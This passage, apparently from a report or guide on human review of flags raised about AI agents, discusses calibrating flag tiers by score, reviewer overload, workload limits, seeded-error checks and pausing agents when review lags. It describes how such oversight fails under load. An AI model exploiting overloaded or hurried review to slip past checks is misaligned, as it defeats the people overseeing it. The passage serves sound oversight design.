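An overloaded middle tier is easiest to diagnose from the scores. If its highest-scoring flags are real 15% of the time and its lowest-scoring flags 0.5%, a new threshold would separate the flags worth opening from those worth only sampling. If people assign the tier themselves, they may be overusing "possible" because it is the one grade nobody can blame them for.

Unexplained dismissals often mean that reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long flags wait, how long each review takes and how many seeded errors reviewers catch. When the workload exceeds the limit, the company should add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important agents. If the average review falls from ten minutes to two while dismissals rise, a stricter dismissal form will mostly produce hurried reasons.
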